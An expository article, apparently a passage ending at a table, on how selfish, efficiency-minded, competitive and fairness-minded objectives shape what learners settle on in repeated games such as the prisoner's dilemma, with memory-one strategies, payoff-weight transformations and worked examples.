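# Selfish, efficiency-minded and fairness-minded objectives in repeated two-player games

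## Repeated dilemmas and how a learner revises its strategy

A repeated game is a model in which the same players meet in the same situation round after round, so each can react to the other's earlier moves. Game theorists use it to study cooperation between parties who have some reason to let each other down. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. They wanted to know whether people would learn to play as the theory of rational self-interest predicts.

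Suppose two players, X and Y, are in a repeated dilemma and revise their strategies as they play. X keeps a change only if X's own average payoff goes up. Y keeps a change only if the sum of the two payoffs goes up. A third kind of player might want only a small gap between the payoffs. All three face the same payoffs and can choose from the same strategies. How does a player's objective change the strategy it settles on?

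Most models of learning in repeated games assume that every player learns selfishly. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) instead let players' objectives vary, and the set-up below is theirs. It distinguishes a player's material payoff, which is what the player receives from the game, from its objective, which is the quantity it tries to increase when it revises its strategy.

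### Four games and their joint payoffs

In each round, both players independently choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The ranking of these four payoffs determines what kind of conflict the players are in.

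In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, since T > R and P > S, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The stag hunt, with R > T > P > S, is named after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can hunt a hare alone. In this game, a player's best reply is to match the other player's choice.

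In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P. Mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so a player facing a defector does better to cooperate, though each would rather be the one who defects. The hero game, with S > T > R ≥ P, also rewards players for choosing different actions, but the lone cooperator gets the larger share. If both are cooperating, one can play the "hero" by switching to D, which raises its own payoff from R to T and the other's from R to S.

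When both players cooperate, they receive a joint payoff of 2R per round. When they alternate, taking turns to cooperate while the other defects, they receive S + T per round. In the stag hunt, R is larger than both S and T, so mutual cooperation always gives the larger joint payoff. In the hero game, S and T are both larger than R, so alternation always does. In the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, mutual cooperation gives more if R is above (S + T)/2, and alternation gives more if R is below it. Some writers define the prisoner's dilemma to require R ≥ (S + T)/2, but McAvoy and colleagues do not, and they simulate games of both kinds, with the payoffs in the table.

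| Game | Ranking | Example (R, S, T, P) | Joint payoff, mutual cooperation | Joint payoff, alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (donation game) | T > R > P > S | (1, −1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, large T | T > R > P > S | (3, −1, 9, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | (5, 1, 4, 2) | 10 | 5 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | (3, 0, 4, −1) | 6 | 4 |
| Snowdrift, large T | T > R > S > P | (3, 0, 9, −1) | 6 | 9 |
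| Hero | S > T > R ≥ P | (1, 3, 2, 0) | 2 | 5 |

Alternation can give a pair a lower joint payoff than mutual defection. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3), a pair that alternates earns 5 per round, while a pair that always defects earns 6. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, the pair also earns 5 per round. This pattern differs from alternation only in how the players divide the total, so a player who considers only the sum has no reason to prefer either.

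### The running example

The first row of the table is a donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b > c. With b = 2 and c = 1, each player gets R = b − c = 1 if both cooperate and P = 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S = −1 and the defector gets T = 2.

The possible results can be plotted on a plane, with X's payoff on the horizontal axis and Y's on the vertical. A single round has four possible outcomes: (0, 0) for mutual defection, (1, 1) for mutual cooperation, (−1, 2) when only X cooperates, and (2, −1) when only Y does. The players' average payoffs over many rounds are a weighted average of these four points, so they always fall within the parallelogram that has the points as its corners. This parallelogram is the feasible region of the game. Payoffs are equal along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the joint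 payoff rises along it from 0 to 2. Alternation lies at the centre, at (½, ½).

On this plane, a selfish X tries to move right, an X who values the joint payoff tries to move up and to the right, and an X who values equality tries to reach the diagonal.

The payoff region has a different shape when alternation beats mutual cooperation. With payoffs (3, −1, 9, 0), the point for mutual cooperation, (3, 3), lies inside a triangle whose long side passes through (4, 4). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that players who randomise independently in a single round cannot reach that side, because they would have to coordinate on who cooperates. In a repeated game, they can use the previous round to tell whose turn it is.

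### Strategies with one round of memory

To use the last round in this way, a player needs a strategy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of five probabilities. The first, p₀, is the probability of cooperating in the opening round. The others, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, where the first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the co-player's.

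Always-defect is the strategy (0; 0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last action, is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0). Entries between 0 and 1 represent strategies that act partly by chance, such as a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates after a defection with probability 1/4. Limiting memory to one round is a severe restriction, but McAvoy and colleagues cite economic experiments in which memory-one strategies approximate human play reasonably well.

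Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In a similar tournament about twenty years later, it came only fourteenth out of fifty. A strategy's success depends on which strategies it meets, so a player who wants to improve has to judge each option against its actual co-player. To do that, it needs a way to calculate what any two strategies earn together.

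### From two strategies to two long-run payoffs

If X uses strategy p and Y uses strategy q, the first-round outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD (X's action first) have probabilities p₀q₀, p₀(1 − q₀), (1 − p₀)q₀ and (1 − p₀)(1 − q₀), respectively. We call this list v₀.

The 4 × 4 transition matrix M gives the probability of moving from each outcome in one round to each outcome in the next. If, after some outcome, X cooperates with probability x and Y with probability y, then the four possible next outcomes have probabilities xy, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y). These form one row of M, and there is one row for each of the four previous outcomes. What X sees as CD, Y sees as DC, so the row for CD combines p_CD with q_DC. Multiplying v₀ by M t times gives the outcome probabilities t rounds after the first, v_t = v₀Mᵗ.

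The last step is to average. After every round the game continues with a probability λ, so a round that lies t rounds ahead counts with weight λᵗ. A factor of 1 − λ turns the total into a payoff per round:

π_X = (1 − λ) · Σ λᵗ · ⟨v_t, (R, S, T, P)⟩

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the angle brackets mean multiplying each outcome's probability by X's payoff from that outcome and adding the four products. The list for Y's payoff π_Y is (R, T, S, P), because Y receives the temptation payoff when X receives the sucker's payoff. The infinite sum Σ λᵗv_t equals v₀(I − λM)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so the payoffs can be computed without simulating each round. McAvoy and colleagues set λ = 0.999 in their simulations, which gives games of 1,000 rounds on average.

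In the running example, X plays tit-for-tat and Y plays always-defect. Since p₀ = 1 and q₀ = 0, the first outcome is certain to be CD. In the row for CD, p_CD and q_DC are both 0, so the next outcome is DD, and the row for DD leads back to DD. X therefore receives −1 in the first round and Y receives 2, and both receive 0 in every later round. The long-run payoffs are −(1 − λ) = −0.001 for X and 2(1 − λ) = 0.002 for Y.

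A very long game can also be described without discounting, by taking the plain average payoff over more and more rounds. For memory-one strategies this average always converges, but *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) notes that the limit may depend on the first moves. For example, consider two players who each copy the other's previous move. If both open with cooperation, they cooperate forever and earn 1 each. If only one opens with defection, they swap moves every round and average ½ each. If both open with defection, they defect forever and earn 0 each.

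If there is any chance of a mistake, the long-run mix of outcomes is unique and does not depend on the starting point, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025). Two error-prone copiers then average (R + S + T + P)/4, which is ½ in the running example, however rare the errors are. Discounting instead treats p₀ as a part of the strategy like any other, and every pair of strategies has well-defined payoffs.

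### Revising a strategy by local search

A player uses a strategy to choose actions from round to round and a learning rule to replace that strategy with another. In the scheme of McAvoy and colleagues, a learning rule consists of an objective, a source for the player's first strategy, a method for generating alternatives and, for a player with more than one objective, a rule for which objective currently applies. If X and Y play strategies p and q, their payoffs π_X and π_Y do not depend on their objectives. An objective matters only when a player decides whether to change strategy.

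The player generates alternatives by local search. It shifts an entry of its current strategy by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, cutting the result off at 0 or 1. It then compares the value of its objective under the old and new strategies, holding the co-player's strategy fixed, and switches only if the new value is strictly higher. In the simulations, both players usually start from random strategies, and a run ends when neither has accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

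A player can revise its strategy this way without knowing the co-player's strategy. It only needs to know whether a change would make things better or worse by its own standard. But this approach is short-sighted, because the player judges each change as if the co-player would never revise its own strategy in response.

Whether a learner accepts a change in strategy depends on its objective. If both players in the running example always defect, both earn 0. Suppose X considers raising p_DD from 0 to 0.1, which means cooperating one time in ten after mutual defection. If Y keeps defecting, X cooperates alone in about one round out of eleven, and the long-run payoffs become roughly −0.09 for X and 0.18 for Y. A selfish X rejects the change because its own payoff falls. An X that wants a larger joint payoff accepts it because the sum rises from 0 to 0.09. An X that wants equal payoffs rejects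 it because the gap between the payoffs grows from 0 to 0.27.

The result also depends on the co-player's strategy. If Y had been playing tit-for-tat, the same change would have raised X's own payoff from 0.002 to about 0.085, so even a selfish learner would have made it. Each time X cooperates alone, Y cooperates in the next round, and X, already back to defecting, collects 2.

### Where the revising stops

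A player's strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player's objective a higher value against the co-player's strategy. Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. Textbooks normally assume selfish players, but the definition works for any objective. With selfish players, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two in which both players choose the same action, and the snowdrift and hero games each have two in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

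Repeating a game adds many more equilibria. In a long donation game, always-defect is a best response to itself, and so is tit-for-tat, although two players who always defect earn nothing and two who play tit-for-tat earn the most the game allows. For selfish players who use the same memory-one strategy, McAvoy and colleagues list four kinds of equilibrium: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, alternation, and pairs of "equalizers", which hold the other player's payoff constant whatever that player does. Knowing that both players are selfish is therefore not enough to predict which equilibrium they will reach.

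A rest point is a pair of strategies at which neither player can improve its objective by moving to a nearby strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, but players who learn by small steps can also get stuck at rest points that are not equilibria, because a better strategy may be too far away for them to find.

Suppose that in the running example X always defects and Y uses (0; 1, 0, 0.3, 0). Y opens with defection, always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and cooperates with probability 0.3 after a round in which only X cooperated. Both earn 0. If X switched to cooperating in every round, Y would join in after about three rounds and stay, and X would earn close to 1. But small changes to X's strategy don't raise its payoff. An X who cooperates now and then after mutual defection loses 1 on each attempt and gets 2 back with probability 0.3, an average loss of 0.4, and adjusting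 the other entries by up to 0.1 at the same time does not turn the loss into a gain. Y can't gain by changing its strategy against a defector either, so two selfish learners would remain at mutual defection. An X who cared about the joint payoff would leave it at the first opportunity, because each attempt lowers X's payoff by 1 and raises Y's by 2.

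## Objectives built from payoff weights

At mutual defection, a selfish X stays where it is and an X who values the joint payoff leaves, because the two give different weight to Y's payoff. McAvoy and colleagues write such weights directly into the objective. They choose two numbers, κ_X and κ_Y, and let X maximise

V_κ = κ_X π_X + κ_Y π_Y

The payoff weights κ = (κ_X, κ_Y) can be positive, negative or zero.

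The weights (1, 0) describe a selfish learner and (1, 1) an efficiency-minded learner, who maximises the joint payoff. With weights (0, 1), X is a pure altruist and tries to raise only Y's payoff. With (1, −1), X is competitive and tries to get as far ahead of Y as possible. The weights (1, θ) cover the cases in between, where X values one unit of Y's payoff as much as θ units of its own.

Against a Y who always defects, cooperating one time in ten after mutual defection lowered X's payoff by 0.09 and raised Y's by 0.18. An objective that gives weight 1 to X's payoff and θ to Y's changes by −0.09 + 0.18θ, so X accepts the change if θ is above 1/2.

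A fairness-minded learner maximises −|π_X − π_Y|, the negative absolute value of the competitive objective. If X is behind, it improves both objectives by catching up. Once X is ahead, a competitive X tries to extend its lead, while a fairness-minded X tries to reduce it.

### Only the direction of the weights matters

Doubling both weights doubles V_κ for every pair of strategies, so it never changes which of two strategies has the higher value. The weights (1, 1), (2, 2) and (½, ½) therefore describe the same learner. Multiplying both weights by a negative number reverses every comparison.

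On the payoff plane, κ is an arrow pointing in the direction X wants to go. A change of strategy that shifts the payoffs by (Δ_X, Δ_Y) raises V_κ if κ_X Δ_X + κ_Y Δ_Y > 0, which means that the shift makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the arrow. The arrow's length makes no difference. (In their simulations, McAvoy and colleagues accept a change only if it raises the objective by more than 10⁻¹², to guard against rounding errors. Strictly speaking, length then matters, but far too little to notice.)

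Since only the direction of the weight vector matters, authors can write the same motive in several ways, and they use the word "altruism" for different weights. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives a player's own payoff weight 1 − δ and the other's payoff weight δ, with δ between 0 and 1. A player with δ = 1/2 is efficiency-minded, and one with δ = 1 is a pure altruist. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives a player's own payoff weight 1 − α and the whole group's payoff weight α. If the group's payoff is the sum π_X + π_Y, the objective is π_X + απ_Y. The paper's "entirely altruistic" player, with α = 1, weights both players' payoffs equally, so it is efficiency-minded.

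In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), each player adds α times the joint payoff to its own, which gives weights (1 + α, α) on its own payoff and the other player's. However large α becomes, a player in this model always gives more weight to its own payoff.

### Splitting an objective into sum and difference

Any weighted payoff objective is a multiple of the joint payoff plus a multiple of X's lead over Y:

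V_κ = ½(κ_X + κ_Y)(π_X + π_Y) + ½(κ_X − κ_Y)(π_X − π_Y)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, since it gives π_X the coefficient κ_X and π_Y the coefficient κ_Y. For a selfish learner, both multiples are ½, so its objective gives equal weight to the joint payoff and to its lead over the other player. A pure altruist has multiples of ½ and −½, so its objective also increases with the joint payoff but decreases as its lead grows.

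With weights (1, θ), the joint payoff is multiplied by (1 + θ)/2 and X's lead by (1 − θ)/2. As θ rises from 0 to 1, X cares less about being ahead, and at θ = 1 only the joint payoff matters. When θ is above 1, X prefers to be behind.

The identity implies that, for a fixed joint payoff, V_κ rises with X's lead, falls with it or does not depend on it. No choice of weights therefore makes V_κ peak at a lead of zero, so the fairness objective needs the absolute value to express a preference for equality.

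### A selfish player in a different game

A learner with any payoff weights behaves exactly like a selfish learner in a game with different one-shot payoffs. To see this, let v be the list of the four outcomes' long-run frequencies, with discounting included:

v = (1 − λ) Σ λᵗv_t

With u_X = (R, S, T, P) and u_Y = (R, T, S, P) for the two lists of one-shot payoffs, π_X = ⟨v, u_X⟩ and π_Y = ⟨v, u_Y⟩. It follows that

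V_κ = κ_X⟨v, u_X⟩ + κ_Y⟨v, u_Y⟩ = ⟨v, κ_X u_X + κ_Y u_Y⟩

The frequencies in v depend on the two strategies and on λ, but not on the payoffs. The right-hand side is therefore the long-run payoff X would get from the same play if its one-shot payoffs were κ_X u_X + κ_Y u_Y. So X accepts the same changes and has the same best responses whether it maximises V_κ in the original game or its own payoff in the transformed game.

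For the running example, the transformed payoffs are as follows.

| Weights | Multiple of the joint payoff | Multiple of X's lead | X's transformed payoffs (CC, CD, DC, DD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), selfish | ½ | ½ | (1, −1, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1), efficiency-minded | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1), altruistic | ½ | −½ | (1, 2, −1, 0) |
| (1, −1), competitive | 0 | 1 | (0, −3, 3, 0) |
| (1, θ) | (1 + θ)/2 | (1 − θ)/2 | (1 + θ, 2θ − 1, 2 − θ, 0) |

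*Social Propensities* (2017) applies the same transformation to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (8, 0, 12, 4), which is the running example with every payoff multiplied by 4 and then increased by 4. If each player values the sum of both payoffs, each gets 16 from mutual cooperation, 12 if only one cooperates and 8 from mutual defection, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

The equivalence applies to each player separately. If X is efficiency-minded and Y is selfish, X acts on the transformed payoffs and Y on the original ones, so in effect they play an asymmetric game. In the model of *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality*, two players with different values of δ face the same objective game but "subjectively play different games". They always play a Nash equilibrium of the subjective game, and they reproduce in proportion to their objective payoffs. The transformation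 describes a player's preferences and leaves its material payoffs unchanged.

The proof works because V_κ is linear, so weighting the two average payoffs gives the same result as weighting the payoffs in each round and then averaging. This equality fails for the fairness-minded objective because the absolute value is not linear. Suppose the players in the running example alternate for a very long time. Each averages ½, so the gap between their long-run payoffs is zero and a fairness-minded learner cannot improve further. But the gap in each round is 3, so a game with one-shot payoffs −|u_X − u_Y|, which are (0, −3, −3, 0), would give alternation an average of −3, the lowest value possible.

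No other list of one-shot payoffs would represent the fairness-minded objective either. A fairness-minded learner ranks alternation above both the pattern where X always cooperates while Y defects and the pattern where Y always cooperates while X defects. In a transformed game, the value of alternation would be the average of the values of those two patterns, so it couldn't be higher than both.

### How much concern makes cooperation worthwhile

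The donation game has a simple structure that makes the role of θ easy to see. Let x be the long-run share of rounds in which X cooperates, and y the share in which Y does. Then π_X = by − cx and π_Y = bx − cy, and the objective with weights (1, θ) is

V = (θb − c)x + (b − θc)y

When X cooperates, it loses c and values Y's gain of b at θb. If θ is greater than c/b, cooperating raises V in that round whatever Y does. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation is dominant in the one-shot game when θ exceeds 1/2. At exactly 1/2, X's one-shot value depends only on Y's action. In the other notations, the same threshold is δ = 1/3 for weights (1 − δ, δ) and α = 1 for weights (1 + α, α).

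The second term gives another threshold, since X wants Y to cooperate only if b is greater than θc, that is, if θ is below b/c = 2. If X could choose any point in the feasible region, it would choose a corner, because a linear objective on a polygon always has a corner among its best points. For θ below 1/2, X prefers (2, −1), where Y cooperates alone. For θ between 1/2 and 2, X prefers mutual cooperation at (1, 1). For θ above 2, X gives Y's payoff so much weight that it would rather cooperate alone, at (−1, 2), than have Y lower its own payoff by cooperating.

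In other prisoner's dilemmas, the weight θ that X must put on Y's payoff to prefer cooperating can depend on what Y does. If Y cooperates, X prefers to cooperate when R + θR > T + θS, or θ > (T − R)/(R − S). If Y defects, the condition is S + θT > P + θP, or θ > (P − S)/(T − P). The two thresholds are equal in the donation game but can be far apart in other games.

| Prisoner's dilemma (R, S, T, P) | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Transformed payoffs for θ = 1 | X's best one-shot reply for θ = 1 |
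|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | (2, 1, 1, 0) | Always cooperate |
| (3, −1, 9, 0) | 3/2 | 1/9 | (6, 8, 8, 0) | Do the opposite of Y |
| (4, 0, 5, 3) | 1/4 | 3/2 | (8, 5, 5, 6) | Do the same as Y |

The same concern for the other player turns one prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation is dominant, another into something like a snowdrift game, and a third into something like a stag hunt. In the third game, if two efficiency-minded players both defect, neither has a reason to switch alone.

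*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken (also called the snowdrift game). It requires only that a player not gain by defecting against a cooperator. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium but does not rule out mutual defection as a second one, as the third row of the table shows.

In a repeated game, X's action also affects what Y does later, so whether θ exceeds c/b no longer determines whether X should cooperate. A selfish X, with θ = 0, does best to cooperate against tit-for-tat. If Y instead cooperates only after rounds in which X defected, an X with θ = 0.8 does best to defect, although its θ is well above 1/2. It gains 0.6 each time it cooperates, but gives up the 1.2 it would gain from Y's cooperation in the next round.

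### Changing one entry at a time

The transformed game describes what X wants, but a learner that searches locally also has to find a strategy that achieves it. McAvoy and colleagues show that V_κ has a convenient shape for this search, at least when X changes a single entry of its memory-one strategy and everything else stays fixed. As that entry increases, V_κ either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant.

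The opening probability p₀ is the easy case. It affects only the first round's outcome probabilities, and the payoffs are linear in it. Each of the other four entries affects a single row of the transition matrix. If X adds z to one of them, both long-run payoffs become fractions with the same denominator, and V_κ has the form

V_κ(z) = (g₁z + g₂)/(h₁z + h₂)

with constants that depend on the rest of the two strategies. The derivative is (g₁h₂ − g₂h₁)/(h₁z + h₂)². Its denominator is positive and its numerator does not contain z, so its sign never changes. In geometrical terms, the pair of payoffs moves along a straight line segment without turning back, and a linear objective can't go up and then down along such a path.

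If Y always defects and X cooperates only after mutual defection, with probability z, then without discounting X cooperates in a fraction z/(1 + z) of all rounds. The payoffs are −z/(1 + z) for X and 2z/(1 + z) for Y. As z increases from 0 to 1, they move along the line segment from (0, 0) to (−½, 1). The objective with weights (1, θ) is (2θ − 1)z/(1 + z), which increases with z if θ is above 1/2 and decreases if θ is below it.

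The fairness objective lacks this property, because the segment can cross the diagonal. Suppose Y cooperates with probability ½ in every round. X does the same after every outcome except mutual defection, where it cooperates with probability p_DD. As p_DD goes from 0 to 1, X's overall cooperation rate rises from 1/3 to 3/5, and its lead over Y falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.3. The competitive objective falls throughout, while the fairness objective rises from −0.5 to 0 at p_DD = ½ and then falls to −0.3.

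### When a small improvement must exist

McAvoy and colleagues use this monotonicity to prove their Proposition 1, a result about local search. Suppose that all five entries of X's strategy lie strictly between 0 and 1, and that the strategy is not a best response to Y's with respect to V_κ. Then there are strategies arbitrarily close to X's current one that give a higher V_κ. This holds for any strategy of Y and any one-shot payoffs.

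The proof assumes that no small improvement exists and derives a contradiction. Moving X a short distance towards a best response would not prove the claim, since V_κ can drop at first even if the whole move would raise it.

If changing one entry affected V_κ, then by monotonicity X could improve by shifting that entry slightly up or down. X can shift it either way because the entry is neither 0 nor 1. So every single-entry change must leave V_κ the same. X can reach any nearby strategy by changing entries one at a time, and the same reasoning applies after each change. V_κ is therefore constant in a small region around X's strategy.

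Along the straight line from X's strategy to a best response, V_κ is a ratio of two polynomials, so if it is constant on any stretch of the line, it is constant on all of it. But the best response has a strictly higher value than X's strategy, which is a contradiction.

When two learners have weighted payoff objectives and both their strategies lie in the interior, local search thus has no rest points other than the Nash equilibria for their objectives. The proposition doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how long a random search takes to find it. X may also have to change more than one entry at once to improve.

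The first step of the argument fails on the boundary. An entry of 0 can only go up and an entry of 1 can only go down, so even when V_κ depends on an entry, moving it in the only available direction may not increase V_κ. The always-defecting X that faces (0; 1, 0, 0.3, 0) is stuck because all its entries are 0 and raising p_DD lowers its payoff.

Starting just inside the boundary might not help. If all of X's entries were 0.01, the proposition would apply and X could make small improvements. But one of these is to lower p_DD, and a selfish X who keeps lowering it can end up back in the corner, so a local improvement does not necessarily lead towards the best response.

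The weight θ that X places on Y's payoff can lead X to attempt cooperation. Each attempt lowers X's payoff by 0.4 on average and raises Y's by 1.7, because Y gains 2 at once and then, with probability 0.3, loses 1 by cooperating in return. X will make the attempt if 1.7θ is greater than 0.4, so a θ of about 0.24 is enough. This is less than half of what X would need against a Y who never cooperates.

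Strategies on the boundary are common in practice. Always-defect and tit-for-tat both lie on it, as does any strategy that sustains unbroken mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Learners also reach it easily, because the search procedure clips any entry that would fall below 0 or rise above 1.

### From Edgeworth's sympathy to social value orientation

The idea of weighting another person's payoff is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth considered two people, X and Y, negotiating a contract, and assumed that each might have some sympathy with the other's interests. If X's own utility is P and Y's is Π, then X maximises P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Edgeworth's λ is the θ of the previous paragraphs, and Y has a separate coefficient. Edgeworth saw an indefinite number of positions between pure egoism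 and pure utilitarianism, in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction".

Edgeworth also worked out that the contract curve, the set of settlements that the two parties cannot change to the advantage of both, becomes shorter as their sympathy grows. It finally shrinks to the one settlement with the greatest total utility. In the running example, the curve shrinks all at once. The two outer edges run from (−1, 2) to (1, 1) and from (1, 1) to (2, −1). If both players have weights (1, θ) with θ below 1/2, any move along either edge raises one player's objective and lowers the other's. When θ is between 1/2 and 2, both players prefer (1, 1) to everything else.

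Almost a century later, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut used transformed payoffs to explain why people in experimental games often choose against their immediate interests. In *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), they distinguished the "given matrix", the payoffs that the situation offers, from the "effective matrix", the payoffs as people value them after taking the other person into account. People act on the effective matrix. The transformed game of McAvoy and colleagues extends this idea to long-run payoffs, but only for transformations that are weighted sums.

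Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weights their own outcome and another person's. *Social Propensities* traces the geometric version to work by Griesinger and Livingston in 1973. One axis shows the person's own outcome, the second shows the other person's, and a motive is a direction on the resulting circle. This matches the arrow κ, whose length is irrelevant.

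Researchers can estimate the direction of a person's payoff weights by having the person choose repeatedly between two ways of paying themselves and someone else, then adding up the choices. All the options lie on a circle. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a test of this type that distinguishes four orientations: altruistic, with weights (0, 1); cooperative, with (1, 1); individualistic, with (1, 0); and competitive, with (1, −1).

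On a circle centred on zero, the option with the largest joint payoff also pays both people the same amount, so the test cannot show whether someone who picks it wants efficiency, equality or both. The psychologist Paul Van Lange, in *The Pursuit of Joint Outcomes and Equality in Outcomes* (1999), treated the two as separate motives and added a third term, for equality, to the weighted sum of own and other's outcomes. In the same year, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a utility function with penalties for inequality. Objectives with such a term are not linear in the payoffs, so in a repeated game it matters whether people care about equality in every round or over the whole game.

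### Payoffs in a common unit

To add π_X and π_Y, X has to measure them in the same unit. Recording Y's payoffs in a different unit multiplies them all by some positive constant k. This doesn't affect a selfish Y, which compares only its own payoffs with each other. But an X with weights (1, 1) now maximises π_X + kπ_Y, with π_Y in the old unit, as if its weights were (1, k).

In the running example, this is enough to change which outcome X likes best.

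| Outcome | Original payoffs (X, Y) | Joint payoff | Joint payoff if k = 3 | Joint payoff if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Only X cooperates | (−1, 2) | 1 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Only Y cooperates | (2, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Both defect | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An efficiency-minded X would most like to cooperate while Y defects when k = 3, and to defect while Y cooperates when k = 0.4. X could undo the rescaling of Y's payoffs by dividing κ_Y by k, but only if it knew k. Saying that X weights both players equally is therefore meaningful only once someone has fixed how Y's unit of payoff compares with X's.

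A fairness-minded learner also needs the two players' payoffs to share a zero point. If every payoff of Y's rises by 1, V_κ rises by the constant κ_Y, and all comparisons between strategies stay the same. But the fairness objective changes, because mutual cooperation now gives (1, 2) and X would see a gap where there was none before. Of the three learners, only the selfish one doesn't need to compare the players' payoffs.

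The obvious convention in a symmetric game is to give both players the same number when they are in the same position. If the payoffs are amounts of money, the joint payoff is a sum of money, but an equal amount may not be worth the same to both players. Edgeworth had to address this problem because he wanted to add up pleasure. He took it as an axiom that "all pleasures are commensurable", and proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit that counts the same for everyone.

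Edgeworth thought that people differ in their capacity for pleasure and that those with a greater capacity should receive more. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he represented each individual by a function that includes this capacity and is modelled on Gustav Fechner's work on the intensity of sensations. In such a scheme, the factor k expresses a contested claim about people's minds.

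Another option is to multiply payoffs instead of adding them. Multiplying all of Y's payoffs by a positive constant k then multiplies every product by k, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* combines altruism with proportional fairness, which compares relative gains and losses. Its condition for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is TS ≤ R², whereas a sum with equal weights would require T + S ≤ 2R. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 8 and P = 2, only the first condition holds, so the product favours mutual cooperation while the sum favours having one player defect. Products avoid the need for a common unit, but they only make sense for positive payoffs with a meaningful zero. They are also not linear, so a learner who maximises the product of the long-run payoffs is not equivalent to a selfish player in a transformed one-shot game.

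## The selfish objective

The selfish objective, V = π_X, needs no common unit of payoff. This objective alone does not determine whether a learner will cooperate, how far ahead it looks or whether it minds if the other player earns more.

### What selfishness does not imply

Suppose Y plays tit-for-tat in the running example. Each time X cooperates, it loses 1 now and gets 2 from Y's cooperation in the next round, which takes place with probability λ. Cooperating once therefore changes X's expected total by −1 + 2λ, which is positive if λ is above 1/2. With λ = 0.999, a selfish X does best to cooperate in every round and earns 1 per round. It would earn about 0.5 per round if it defected every other round, and 0.002 if it always defected.

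*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines "partners" as strategies that are never the first to defect and that can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. Against a partner, a selfish player maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully. The paper characterises the partners among strategies that react to the co-player's last n moves, so this kind of cooperation is not limited to strategies with one-round memory.

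A player who looked only at the current round would defect against tit-for-tat, but π_X covers all rounds. Local search is short-sighted for a separate reason, and an efficiency-minded learner that searches the same way is short-sighted too. A selfish learner can also look further ahead. "Learning with opponent-learning awareness" (Foerster et al., 2018), for example, accounts for how the co-player will learn, although it requires a lot of information about the co-player.

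A competitive X, with weights (1, −1), would respond to tit-for-tat by always defecting. This gives X its largest possible lead, 0.003 points per round, but X gives up almost a full point per round to get it. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws the same distinction between classical game theory, where a player would accept a change that helps it but helps its rival more, and two-player evolutionary contests, where a player would turn that change down.

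### Which strategies are equilibria against themselves

Akin worked out which memory-one strategies sustain mutual cooperation between selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) extended the analysis to other two-action games and to two other outcomes, alternation and mutual defection. The table gives the conditions for two players who use the same strategy in a game without discounting.

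| Outcome | Conditions for an equilibrium | With payoffs (1, −1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | p_CC = 1; (T − R)p_DC ≤ (R − S)(1 − p_CD); (T − R)p_DD ≤ (R − P)(1 − p_CD) | p_CC = 1; p_DC ≤ 2(1 − p_CD); p_DD ≤ 1 − p_CD |
| Alternation | p_CD = 0; p_DC = 1; (T − S)p_CC ≤ 2(T − R); (T − S)p_DD ≤ S + T − 2P | p_CD = 0; p_DC = 1; p_CC ≤ 2/3; p_DD ≤ 1/3 |
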